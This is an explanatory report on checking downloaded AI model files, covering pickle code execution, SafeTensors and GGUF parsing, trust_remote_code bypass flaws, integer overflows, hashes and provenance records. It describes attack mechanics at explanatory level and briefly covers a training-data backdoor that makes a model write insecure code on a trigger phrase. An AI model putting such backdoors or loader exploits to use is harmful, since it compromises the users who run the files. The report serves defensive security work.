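# Verifying AI model weights before use: file formats, converters, release archives, hashes and provenance records

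## Model files and four questions to ask about them

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them as "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machine. Several people or organizations often handle the files before they reach the user, and any of them could damage or tamper with the files. A careful user therefore checks the files before using them.

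Model files store weights in tensors, which are named arrays of numbers, each with a shape and a number type. One tensor in a large language model might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers, and the model has hundreds of tensors. The number type sets how many bits each number uses. Developers commonly publish weights in 16-bit types, which use two bytes per number, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and one with 400 billion takes up 800. They usually split models this large into many files.

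A model's repository, its folder on a hosting site, can hold configuration, tokenizer files (the tables that software uses to cut text into pieces for the model), custom code and deployment instructions as well as weights. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), a paper on how institutions admit outside software, points out that some of these files are inert data while others can execute.

### From the training run to a laptop

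Heron is an invented model with 70 billion weights. Its developer trains it and saves it as a checkpoint, the set of files that holds the weights and settings. Up to this point the developer controls nearly everything, though its training data suppliers and the owner of any rented computers have some influence. The developer then uploads the checkpoint to a hub such as Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models.

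A 140-gigabyte model will not fit in an ordinary laptop's memory. So a volunteer with no tie to the developer downloads the checkpoint and runs a converter, a program that rewrites it as GGUF, the single-file format that llama.cpp and related programs read. The volunteer also quantises the weights, storing each in about four bits instead of sixteen, which shrinks the file to roughly 40 gigabytes and changes the weights slightly. The result depends on both the settings the volunteer chooses and the code the converter's programmers wrote.

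Next the volunteer uploads the new file under their own account. The hub's operator controls storage and delivery, and anyone who steals the volunteer's password can replace the file. Finally the laptop's owner downloads the file and opens it with a program written by another group of programmers. The part of that program that interprets the file's structure is called the parser.

The laptop's owner now depends on at least five parties and has probably heard of only two of them. Records of the route are also incomplete. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced vulnerable models into program code, software packages, derivative models and finished applications, and found that existing metadata only partly links them.

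### Why loading a model could run a program

Much of the distrust of model files comes from pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. Python's manual describes pickle as converting a structure of Python objects into a stream of bytes and back again. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training models, adopted pickle for its saved files, so a great many checkpoints are pickles.

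A pickle holds a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and the program that loads the file carries them out in order. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that one kind of instruction imports a Python function by name, and another calls that function with arguments supplied by the file. Plain pickle does not limit which function is called, so a file can call one that runs any command on the computer. *Malicious Models*, a tutorial from the security training firm 8kSec, builds a working example in 109 bytes. The file has the ordinary name pytorch_model.bin, and its command runs during loading, before the model has processed any input. The Python manual advises, "Only unpickle data you trust."

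PyTorch has since reduced this risk by making weights_only the default setting for its loading function, torch.load, in version 2.6. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the loader in this mode accepts only the functions and classes it needs to rebuild tensors and some simple types, and it cannot import anything else while reading. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the notice that announced the switch, cited a recent attack by an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, to show that the old default was dangerous.

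The restricted mode has also had security flaws. *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in the GitHub Advisory Database, reports that in versions before 2.6 an attacker could run code even with the restriction switched on. *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), published in the same database in January 2026, describes a second flaw that let a crafted checkpoint corrupt the computer's memory, possibly helping an attacker run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed this second flaw. The researcher Ji'an Zhou found both.

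PyTorch's own guidance is slightly inconsistent. *SECURITY.md*, the security policy for version 2.6, calls the restricted mode "secure to our knowledge", though with a larger attack surface than SafeTensors. The manual page for *torch.load* tells users never to load data from an untrusted source. Given the two flaws, the stricter advice is the one to follow. Users may also turn the restriction off when they shouldn't. When the restricted loader rejects a file, its error message explains how to do this and warns that it is only for trusted sources, but a user in a hurry may skip the warning.

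SafeTensors avoids the problem because it stores a text header followed by raw numbers, with no instructions to execute. The PyTorch Foundation now hosts the format, according to SecurityBrief US. But pickle is still in use. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of the models it studied on Hugging Face existed only as pickles, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded, and that users downloaded pickle-only models more than 400 million times a month. *DITTO* (2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 recently created, popular repositories. The two samples differ too much for the lower figure to show a decline.

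### Hashes, signatures, provenance records and transparency logs

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. The common SHA-256 method gives 64 characters whether the file is a photograph or an 800-gigabyte model. Changing a single bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same one. A user who has the expected hash can therefore tell whether the right bytes arrived. *Caleta* (2026), a paper on a tool for documenting local model runs, stresses that the strength of this check depends on how the user obtained the expected hash. An intruder who can replace a file on a web page can often also replace the hash listed beside it.

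A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a particular key. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. Hugging Face says that a signed upload guarantees where a file came from, but not that the file is safe.

A provenance record lists the inputs, tools and settings used to make an artifact. For the quantised Heron, it would give the hash of the original checkpoint, the converter's version and the quantisation settings. The record is reliable only if the person who wrote it was honest and careful. General software already has tools for recording provenance. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) credits the in-toto and Sigstore projects with establishing provenance and signing for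 software, and SLSA with arranging such practices into levels of maturity.

A transparency log is a public list to which people can add entries, but nobody can remove or change old ones without being noticed. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes that developers enter the hashes of their training datasets in such a log before training starts, so that nobody can revise the account afterwards. A developer can still make a false entry, but it stays visible, so others can hold the developer to it.

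### The four questions

"Is this model safe?" runs together several things that a user has to check by different means. It helps to ask four narrower questions:

1. Is the file safe to open, or could reading it crash the program or run an attacker's code?
2. Is the file unaltered, meaning byte for byte what its publisher released?
3. Is it a correct derivation of its stated source?
4. Does the model behave well when someone runs it?

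Heron can fail any one of these and pass the rest. Suppose the developer's original contains an extremely long tokenizer entry, and the volunteer's converter copies it faithfully. The GGUF file is then a correct derivation, it arrives intact, and the model gives good answers. But an out-of-date program on the laptop reserves too little memory for the entry and overwrites other memory, so the file is unsafe to open there. The same file would be harmless in a patched program, so safety in this sense depends on both the file and the program that opens it.

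Suppose a mirror site delivers a different volunteer's quantisation of Heron, made just as honestly at five bits per weight. The file opens safely, derives correctly from the original and behaves well, but it is not the file the laptop's owner selected, so its hash will not match.

The volunteer may also convert last year's Heron by mistake and label the result as this year's. The hash matches because the volunteer computed it from the mislabelled file. The file opens without trouble and the older model works well, so the only thing wrong is the stated source.

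In the last case, someone has planted examples in the training data that teach Heron to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The developer signs the checkpoint in good faith, the volunteer converts it correctly, and the harmful behaviour (a backdoor) reaches the laptop even though the files pass every check.

Some developers of checking tools make the same distinctions. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a program that checks a model's hash before anything opens the file, and presents it as a complement to safe loading, malware detection and proof of the publisher's identity.

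Derivation is also hard to verify. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is named for the gap between the original file a developer signs and the quantised file people use. The signature doesn't cover the quantised file because its bytes are different. In principle, a second person can check a conversion by repeating it and comparing the results. But *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that no independent party can detect tampering by retraining a model and comparing hashes, because training has no single correct output. That leaves evidence that the developer followed a particular procedure under controlled conditions.

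### How users judge a "safe" setting

People who load models tend to trust reassuring labels too much. The best evidence comes from *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), which examined five frameworks and five hubs and then surveyed users.

The technical half of the study shows why the labels deserve suspicion. The team focused on Keras, a framework with a setting named safe_mode, and Skops, a library advertised as offering "secure persistence" for models from another framework, scikit-learn. Both describe a model in JSON, a plain text format that contains no executable code. The researchers nonetheless found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a malicious model run code during loading. In one, the JSON text listed a Python function for running commands as if it were a layer of the model, and Keras called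 it. In another, Keras ignored safe_mode without warning for files in an older format. The maintainers fixed all six. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code", so loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code.

When the team uploaded its attacks to Hugging Face, with permission, the hub labeled two of the Skops files "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported the format.

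The researchers recruited people for the survey through social media and direct contact, without telling them it was about security. Sixty-two people completed it, and the analysis covers the 53 who had loaded or shared models. They rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they were with each of four short scripts that load a shared model, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

| Script | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
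|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe_mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant, and the Keras effect was much larger (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹, against 0.005 for PyTorch). Digregorio and colleagues suggest that the names of the settings may explain part of the difference. PyTorch's restricted mode also requires users to supply the model's code separately, which may itself have looked risky. Of the 53, 39 said that loading from a hub with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable.

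Some of that extra comfort is reasonable, because both settings block the simplest attacks. But it is worrying that only four of the 44 participants whose main field was not cybersecurity were still concerned about code execution once safe_mode was on. This group is small and self-selected, as the researchers acknowledge, and the survey measured stated comfort, not what people do at work. It also did not ask about SafeTensors or GGUF, which the team left for future research, so the figures should not be used to judge those formats.

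### Untrusted until checked

It is sensible to treat every model file, even one from a reputable developer, as untrusted until it has passed the checks that matter for its intended use. The secure-coding guide *CWE-502* from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that even data from a trusted source needs to be checked for tampering in transit.

Some of these precautions are quick. Computing a hash requires reading every byte once, which takes about five minutes for the full 140-gigabyte Heron on a drive that reads 500 megabytes a second. Other precautions need more work. 8kSec recommends fixing the exact revision in advance, scanning it, and loading it in an isolated environment without open network access. Fixing the revision matters because a scan of one version doesn't cover a newer one that the program might fetch later. PyTorch warns that one of its own safety checks, on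 tensors that store only their non-zero values, may be slow for large checkpoints. Old checkpoints that contain whole Python objects may not load in the restricted mode, in which case someone has to decide whether to trust them.

Many organisations pay a platform to do some of the checking. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* describes how Hugging Face's integration with Microsoft's Azure cloud admits only models that use SafeTensors, pass a security scan and stay within limits on custom code. This saves the organisations effort but gives them one more party to rely on.

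Checking derivation takes more resources. To confirm that the volunteer's 40-gigabyte file came from the 140-gigabyte original, the laptop's owner would need the original as well, plus the volunteer's exact tools and settings. Checking behaviour has no definite end, because nobody can try a model on every possible input.

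## SafeTensors files and the configuration that travels with them

SafeTensors, the code-free alternative to pickle, is now the default format for distributing models on the Hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). But the program that reads a SafeTensors file must still handle malformed files, and the library that builds the model also reads a configuration file from the same repository. Since 2023, researchers have found far more serious flaws in the handling of configuration than in the format.

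### The layout, byte by byte

A SafeTensors file has three parts, according to the format's documentation, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*. The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, N, stored with its least significant byte first. The next N bytes are the header, which is JSON text. The rest is the data buffer, which contains the tensors' raw numbers packed end to end.

For each tensor, the header gives a name, a data type, a shape and two offsets. The offsets are relative to the start of the data buffer, not the file. The first is the position of the tensor's first byte and the second is the position just after its last, so the difference is the tensor's size in bytes. The header may also have an entry called `__metadata__` for free-form notes, which must be plain text.

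Take a file with two tensors. Tensor "a" is a 2 × 2 grid of 32-bit numbers, and tensor "b" is a row of three 16-bit numbers. The header is:

```
{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]},"b":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[3],"data_offsets":[16,22]}}
```

This text is 112 characters long, so the whole file takes up 142 bytes:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 112, the length of the header |
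| 8–119 | The header |
| 120–135 | Tensor "a": four numbers of four bytes each |
| 136–141 | Tensor "b": three numbers of two bytes each |

To read "b" without reading "a", a program adds 8, 112 and 16 to get position 136, then reads 22 − 16 = 6 bytes. This is useful when several processors share a large model and each needs only some of the weights. Hugging Face reports that the format cut the time to load the language model BLOOM onto eight graphics processors (GPUs) from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

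### What a careful reader checks

Whoever made the file chose every number in the header, so a reader should test those numbers before relying on them. Hugging Face's own reader is the reference that other programmers copy. Its source code, docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, makes these checks before it hands over any tensor:

| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The header is no longer than 100,000,000 bytes | A file could force the reader to process an enormous piece of text |
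| The header ends inside the file | The reader could run past the end of the file |
| The first tensor starts at offset 0, and each later one starts where the previous one ended | Overlapping tensors could make a small file fill a lot of memory, and gaps could hide other data |
| Each tensor's size equals its shape multiplied by the width of its number type | A program that relied on the shape could read beyond the tensor's data |
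| The last tensor ends exactly where the file ends | The file could be cut short, or have something else attached |

In the two-tensor file, moving the start of "b" from 16 to 12 would make it overlap "a", and the reader would reject the file. It would also reject a shape of [4] for "b", because four 16-bit numbers need 8 bytes and the offsets allow only 6. One of the library's tests lists ten tensors that all share the same 16 bytes, and passes only if the reader rejects them.

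The size check can overflow because computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. A tensor with 2³² rows and 2³² columns has 2⁶⁴ entries, one more than the largest number that 64 bits can hold. Ordinary 64-bit multiplication wraps around to zero, so the tensor would appear to need no data and would match an empty stretch of the file. The reference reader instead uses multiplication that reports the overflow.

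The reference reader does not check the weight values, which may include infinities or the special value "not a number". It also does not enforce the format's rule that the header must begin with an opening brace. The check is in the source code but disabled, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0, although another note in the same file refers to version 0.6.0. The reference reader therefore opens a file whose header begins with a space, while a program that follows the documentation strictly will refuse it. This difference is unlikely to hurt anyone, but larger differences between readers can cause harm.

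### The 2023 security review

Early in the format's life, the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, together with Hugging Face and the AI company Stability AI, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the library. The results are in Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. Two consultants spent a total of two person-weeks on the review, from March 20 to 24, 2023. They read the code of the main library and the code that connects it to Python, ran automated analysis tools, and wrote tests that saved and reloaded random tensors.

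They reported ten problems:

| Severity | Number |
|---|---|
| High | 0 |
| Medium | 3 |
| Low | 3 |
| Informational | 3 |
| Undetermined | 1 |

Nine of the ten concerned data checking. The reviewers rated the library's protection against memory errors "strong", but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation "weak".

The consultants found that the SafeTensors parser did not check where the last tensor ended, so anyone could add data to the end of a valid file. Programs that open ZIP and PDF files tolerate unrelated bytes before the real content, so an attacker could append a ZIP archive to a SafeTensors file and make a file that was valid in both formats. The Keras framework uses ZIP for its model files. One program could therefore load a harmless SafeTensors model while another loaded a backdoored Keras model from the same file, and a hash check would pass both times. To demonstrate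 the technique, the consultants published their report as a PDF that is also a ZIP archive containing four sample files.

Hugging Face fixed this by adding the last check in the table of reader checks. An attacker might still choose a header length whose bytes match the opening signature of another format, but the limit on header size makes this much harder. For example, if the fourth byte of the signature is a letter, the header length would be more than a billion bytes, which is over the limit.

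The consultants also worried that the JSON standard does not say what to do when a name appears twice. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the reference reader rejected such files, while Python's built-in parser kept the last entry and a popular Go parser kept the first. Two programs could therefore load different tensors from the same file. The documentation now forbids duplicate names, with the caveat that "Not all parsers may respect this."

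On April 26, 2023, the firm checked the fixes and counted nine of the ten problems as resolved. The remaining problem was that the library accepts empty tensors. Hugging Face had banned them, then reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain them. Among the resolved problems, Hugging Face changed the code to stop overflows and attached data, but only improved the documentation for duplicate names and infinities. A script that converted pickles to SafeTensors could run an attacker's code, so Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation. Hugging Face has not adopted the reviewers' recommendations to replace JSON with a binary header or to add a signature and version number to the format.

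EleutherAI announced the result in a post titled *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. It correctly reported that the review found no critical flaw that let an attacker run code. But the title is a stronger claim than two person-weeks of work on one version of one library can support, and the reviewers warned against treating their list of findings as complete.

### Reports since the review

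Hugging Face confirmed the 2023 findings by fixing nine of them. The evidence for later flaws in SafeTensors readers is weaker. Finders posted four reports on Hugging Face describing ways to crash or misuse a reader, but none includes confirmation from the maintainers.

PhonkAlphabet, in *Vulnerability Report*, argues that a header with 100,000 tensor entries can exhaust a server's processor and memory while staying under the size limit. The reference reader does limit only the header's size in bytes, not the number of entries, but the report gives no timings or memory measurements. An entry like those in the two-tensor example takes about 55 bytes, so 100,000 of them fill roughly 6 megabytes, which a modern parser should handle quickly. A header near the limit could hold more than a million entries. A service that opens many strangers' files at once would have more reason to worry, and could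 set its own lower limit.

A May 2026 report, *safetensors-poc*, concerns the overflow problem from 2023. It points out that a function for creating a tensor view still uses ordinary multiplication, and the source code on docs.rs confirms this. The danger is probably smaller than the report's "High" rating implies, because when the library opens a file, it uses the safe version of the check and never calls this function. An attacker would need a program that passes an untrusted shape to the function directly.

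The other two reports concern third-party readers. *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* describes a reader written in C that checks where a tensor starts but not where it ends. Its 75-byte sample file lists a tensor with a million numbers but supplies data for only one, so a program that relies on the shape would read unrelated memory. The reference reader would reject that file because the size doesn't match the shape. *fastsafetensors header DoS* reports that a faster alternative reader crashes when the header contains an unknown number type. If both reports are right, users cannot assume that every program that opens SafeTensors files makes the reference reader's checks.

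### Why a repository can run code when its weights cannot

A SafeTensors file stores tensors but doesn't specify how a program should use them. In Heron's repository, as in most, that information is in config.json, a text file that lists the model type and settings such as the number of layers. Hugging Face's Transformers, the most widely used library for loading language models, reads config.json, picks the matching code from its own collection and then loads the weights into it.

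The collection sometimes has no code for a new design. The developer can then put Python files in the repository and point to them with the auto_map entry in config.json. Transformers runs those files only if the user sets the trust_remote_code option to True. The default is False, and many organizations require that setting in their rules for safe model loading.

When the option is on, the format of the weights gives no protection. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the software company JFrog found in November 2026. A fake language model's config.json used auto_map to point to Python files that stole passwords and keys. These files ran before the library read any weights. JFrog found no sign of a real victim. This attack needed the user's permission, but flaws in several libraries have let other attacks work without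 it.

### CVE-2026-4372

The best documented of these flaws is CVE-2026-4372 (a CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws). It let a single line in config.json make Transformers download and run a stranger's code even with trust_remote_code set to False. *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, by Pluto Security, the firm that found the flaw, traces it to several programming decisions, each fairly ordinary.

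When Transformers read config.json, it copied every field it didn't recognize onto an internal configuration object, including fields meant only for the library's own use. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, determined which code ran attention, the calculation by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. The library removed this field when it saved a configuration, but not when it loaded one. During loading, it replaced only the public version of the field with the user's choice.

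That field became dangerous because of Hub Kernels, which Hugging Face had added in March 2025 to let people share kernels (small, fast routines for particular processors) through the Hub. If the field contained something that looked like a repository's name, Transformers downloaded the Python package from that repository and imported it. Python runs a package's opening code on import, so whoever owned the repository could run anything the user could. The model then loaded normally, with no warning.

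The attack worked only if the user had installed an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security lists the affected versions of Transformers as 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, while *CVE-2026-4372* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists every version before 5.3.0. The narrower range is probably right, because Pluto Security identifies the code change that introduced the flaw. Either way, anyone using a version before 5.3.0 should upgrade.

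Version 4.56.0 came out on August 29, 2025, and the fix followed in version 5.3.0 on March 4, 2026, so the flaw was open for 187 days. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in that time, but only about 1.7 million of the kernels package. Download counts exceed the number of machines because automated systems install the same software repeatedly, but the second number is a much better guide to how many people were at risk. Pluto Security argues that the kernels requirement "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", because people tend to install kernels on GPU servers that hold valuable credentials. That is a fair point about which machines were exposed, but the requirement must also have protected most ordinary users.

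Hugging Face fixed the flaw by making Transformers ignore the dangerous internal field, and a similar one, when it reads a configuration. Transformers also now refuses to load kernels from outside an official collection unless the user has set trust_remote_code to True. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields to a list of forbidden ones, because programmers can forbid only the fields they know to be dangerous. The change to kernel loading partly addresses this concern, because it would still block the download if an attacker found another route to the loader.

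Hugging Face confirmed the flaw but rated it 7.8 out of 10 (High), lower than the 9.6 (Critical) its finders had proposed. The release notes for 5.3.0 mentioned an unspecified "security vulnerability" in a list of routine kernel fixes, and the CVE entry did not appear until 81 days later, on May 24. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

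### Other ways past the setting

NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* describes a flaw similar to CVE-2026-4372. It affected LightGlue, a model for matching points between images, in Transformers 5.2.0. LightGlue contains a second model, and Transformers took the trust_remote_code value for that inner model from config.json. An attacker could use that file to allow remote code even when the user had refused it.

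vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, has had at least three similar flaws. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, versions before 0.11.1 followed the auto_map entry for one family of models without regard to the user's setting. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, describes the same failure in vLLM's general code for choosing a model. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* then reports that the code for two particular models had the value True written into it, which overrode the user's False. In July 2026 Mascellino, in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three more flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models.

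These mistakes happen because large libraries fetch code in many places, and programmers have to remember to check the user's permission in each one. CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder example from September. Versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1 of Transformers saved a repository's custom text-generation code to the user's disk before asking for permission, and left it there if the user refused. The code did not run then, but the center warned that a later, trusted load might use the copy in that folder. Hugging Face had published no fix when the warning appeared, so the center advised users to clear the folder periodically.

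Some configuration files can also make a library read the wrong files. When a model is split into many SafeTensors files, a small index file records which tensor is in which file. OSV's *CVE-2026-75104* (2026) reports that Transformers, up to version 5.15.0, did not check the file names in this index. An attacker could enter a path outside the model's folder and make the library read other files on the computer. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-64045* (2026) describes the same flaw in Diffusers before version 0.39.1. Both databases rate the problem as medium, which seems reasonable because the library only reads the file and the attacker would still need a way to get the contents out.

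### When metadata names a function

Libraries for more specialized models have a related problem that doesn't involve trust_remote_code. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found it in three: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's forecasting library Uni2TS, and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL).

All three libraries used Hydra, a configuration tool from Meta. Hydra has a function that builds an object from the name of a Python class and some settings. The libraries' programmers wanted to describe a model's parts as text and rebuild them from that description. They seem to have overlooked that the function accepts the name of anything Python can call, including functions that run arbitrary commands. The libraries passed it unchecked text from the model's metadata, so whoever wrote the metadata could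 choose which function to call and with what arguments.

The three libraries kept the metadata in different places. NeMo packs a settings file and the weights into one archive. Uni2TS loads its weights only from SafeTensors files, and the dangerous text was in config.json. FlexTok could also read its settings from the `__metadata__` entry inside the SafeTensors header. Such a file could pass every check in the reference reader because the entry contained only text, as the format requires. The file became dangerous only when FlexTok gave that text to Hydra.

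Palo Alto Networks told the developers in April 2025, and all of them confirmed the problem by changing their code:

| Library | Fix |
|---|---|
| NeMo (CVE-2025-23304) | Version 2.3.2 checks each name, and then what the name refers to, against lists of permitted items |
| Uni2TS (CVE-2026-22584) | A list of permitted modules, added on July 31, 2025 |
| FlexTok | A simpler settings format and a list of permitted classes, added in June 2025 |

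NeMo checks both the name and what it refers to, because a permitted package may have imported a dangerous function, which an attacker can then reach through a name that starts with that package's. Hydra's developers have written a list of forbidden names, but Unit 42 easily got around it this way, and the developers warn users in the documentation not to rely on the list alone.

As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws, but the flaws could affect many models. In January 2026, the Hub held more than 700 models in NeMo's format, and the NeMo flaw dated back to at least 2020. The researchers also counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on the Hub, almost 50 of which use Hydra. Those libraries are not necessarily vulnerable, because Hydra is safe when the settings come from the user's own files.

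### Protecting the machine that loads the model

Upgrading the libraries fixes known flaws, but new ones keep appearing. Pluto Security suggests rejecting any config.json that contains unexpected fields beginning with an underscore. This check would have blocked attacks using CVE-2026-4372, but not those using the LightGlue flaw, which involved a field with an ordinary name.

8kSec recommends loading models in isolation, which is more dependable because it doesn't require predicting the next flaw. Pluto Security gives the same advice and also recommends keeping passwords and keys out of the isolated environment, so that there is little to steal if code in the repository does run. If the user has downloaded the model's files beforehand, cutting off the network also blocks attacks like CVE-2026-4372 that fetch their code during loading.

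A user who already has trusted code for the model's design can also take only the SafeTensors files from the repository and supply the configuration from a trusted copy. That removes the attacker's config.json, but it doesn't help with a new design whose only code is in the repository. In that case, someone has to read that code before running it.

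## GGUF files, their parsers and their chat templates

A SafeTensors repository keeps its weights and configuration in separate files. GGUF puts both into one file, along with the tokenizer and the chat template, a small program that formats a conversation before the model processes it. Heron's user therefore downloads only one file, but the parser has much more to interpret. The llama.cpp parser is written in C++, where a wrong size can corrupt memory, and researchers have found a series of such errors since 2024. In 2026, two teams showed that an attacker can change how a model behaves by editing only the template.

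### The layout of a GGUF file

According to *gguf.md*, Debian's copy of the format's specification, a GGUF file starts with a "magic number", the four letters GGUF, which programs use to recognize the format. The format's version (currently 3), the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries follow in that order.

Each metadata entry is a key-value pair, stored as a name (such as general.architecture), then a code for one of thirteen types, then the value. The types include whole numbers of several sizes, text and arrays. Text begins with its length in bytes. An array begins with the type and number of its elements, which may themselves be arrays.

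After the metadata, the file lists each tensor's name, number of dimensions (at most four for now), size in each dimension, data type and offset. As in SafeTensors, the offset is measured from the start of the tensor data. Zero bytes then pad the file to the next multiple of the alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the metadata sets another value in general.alignment. The tensor data follows.

A file with one metadata entry and one tensor, a 2 × 4 grid of 32-bit numbers named "a", takes up 160 bytes:

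| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The letters GGUF |
| 4–7 | Version: 3 |
| 8–15 | Number of tensors: 1 |
| 16–23 | Number of metadata entries: 1 |
| 24–68 | The entry general.architecture, of type text, with the value "llama" |
| 69–109 | The description of tensor "a" |
| 110–127 | Padding, up to the next multiple of 32 |
| 128–159 | The tensor's eight numbers |

A SafeTensors reader needs only the header's length to find the data, but a GGUF reader must first work through every metadata entry and tensor description, because each one starts where the previous one ends. If the recorded length of the text "llama" were wrong by one, the reader would look for the tensor's description in the wrong place. A real model's metadata includes the whole tokenizer, often more than 100,000 pieces of text, each with its own length.

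### How a wrong number corrupts memory

To load a tensor, a program reserves a block of memory and copies the data into it. C and C++ do not check that the data fits. If the block is too small, the excess overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker who chose that data can sometimes make the program run malicious code. If the program reads past the end of a block, it reads unrelated data, which may include passwords.

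Nearly every number in a GGUF file, including the counts, string lengths, dimensions, offsets and alignment, affects how much memory the parser reserves or where it reads. As with a SafeTensors header, the parser has to check each one.

Even a parser that makes these checks can get them wrong if a size overflows, as in the SafeTensors example with 2³² rows and columns. In a smaller example, a parser might use 8-bit whole numbers, which run from 0 to 255 and then wrap round to 0, so 256 becomes 0 and 264 becomes 8. A file describes a tensor with 33 rows and 8 columns, at one byte per entry, but contains only 8 bytes of data. The tensor needs 33 × 8 = 264 bytes, but the parser calculates 8, which matches the data in the file, so it accepts the tensor. It then reserves 8 bytes, and any later code that goes through all 33 rows runs 256 bytes past the end of the block.

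Addition can wrap too. Rounding 250 up to the next multiple of 32 gives 256, which becomes 0 in an 8-bit number. A parser can avoid overflow when checking rows and columns by dividing instead of multiplying. Since 255 ÷ 8 is just under 32, at most 31 rows of 8 fit, so the parser rejects 33. Real parsers mostly use 64-bit numbers, but the dimensions in a GGUF file can be large enough to overflow those too.

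Some other languages reduce the danger. Candle, Hugging Face's machine-learning library written in Rust, had a similar overflow in its GGUF reader. According to a fix that a contributor proposed in June (GitHub, 2026), the overflow made Candle's debug builds stop with an error. Rust also checks ordinary array accesses while a program runs, so a mistake like this is more likely to crash the program than to give an attacker control.

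### Three overflows in llama.cpp

The security researcher Neil Archibald reported the first GGUF parser flaws in January 2024. The developers learned of them on the 23rd and released patches on the 29th (Willison, *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*). A flaw in the tokenizer code, fixed in build b5662, followed in June 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) describes how a crafted vocabulary could overflow a block of memory, much like the overlong tokenizer entry in the Heron example.

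The next three flaws involved integer overflow in sizes. CVE-2025-53630 was in the function that opens a GGUF file and adds up its tensor sizes. According to the maintainers' advisory on GitHub, a crafted file could make this total wrap around yet still pass the parser's checks. The program could then look for a tensor outside the memory it had reserved. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) identifies the code change that fixed the flaw.

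NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) describes another overflow in the same function, in code that the first fix did not cover. It made the program reserve too little memory and then write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of that memory.

CVE-2026-33298 was in ggml_nbytes, the function that calculates a tensor's size in bytes. According to the maintainers' advisory, ggml-org's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026), the function calculates the distance from the tensor's first entry to its last, then adds the width of one entry. For the 33 × 8 tensor, that is 32 steps of 8 bytes down the rows, 7 steps of 1 byte along the columns, and 1 byte for the last entry, so the total should be 256 + 7 + 1 = 264 bytes. In 8-bit arithmetic the 256 becomes 0, and the function returns 8.

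In llama.cpp, the same mistake could make a tensor that needed exabytes (billions of gigabytes) appear to need about 4 megabytes. The loader checked that the number of entries would fit in a 64-bit number, but each entry can take several bytes, so the size in bytes could still overflow.

| Flaw | Published | Severity (out of 10) | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53630 | July 10, 2025 | 8.9 | Commit 26a48ad, after build b5853 |
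| CVE-2026-27940 | March 12, 2026 | 7.8 | Build b8146 |
| CVE-2026-33298 | March 24, 2026 | 7.8 | Build b7824 |

The two 7.8 ratings come from the listings at Intruder and in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026). They do not mean that the newer flaws are milder, because the 2025 score was calculated differently. It uses a later version of the rating scale and is based on an attack over a network that needs no action by a user, as could happen to a service that accepts uploads. The 2026 scores are based on someone having to open the file, which is the situation of Heron's user.

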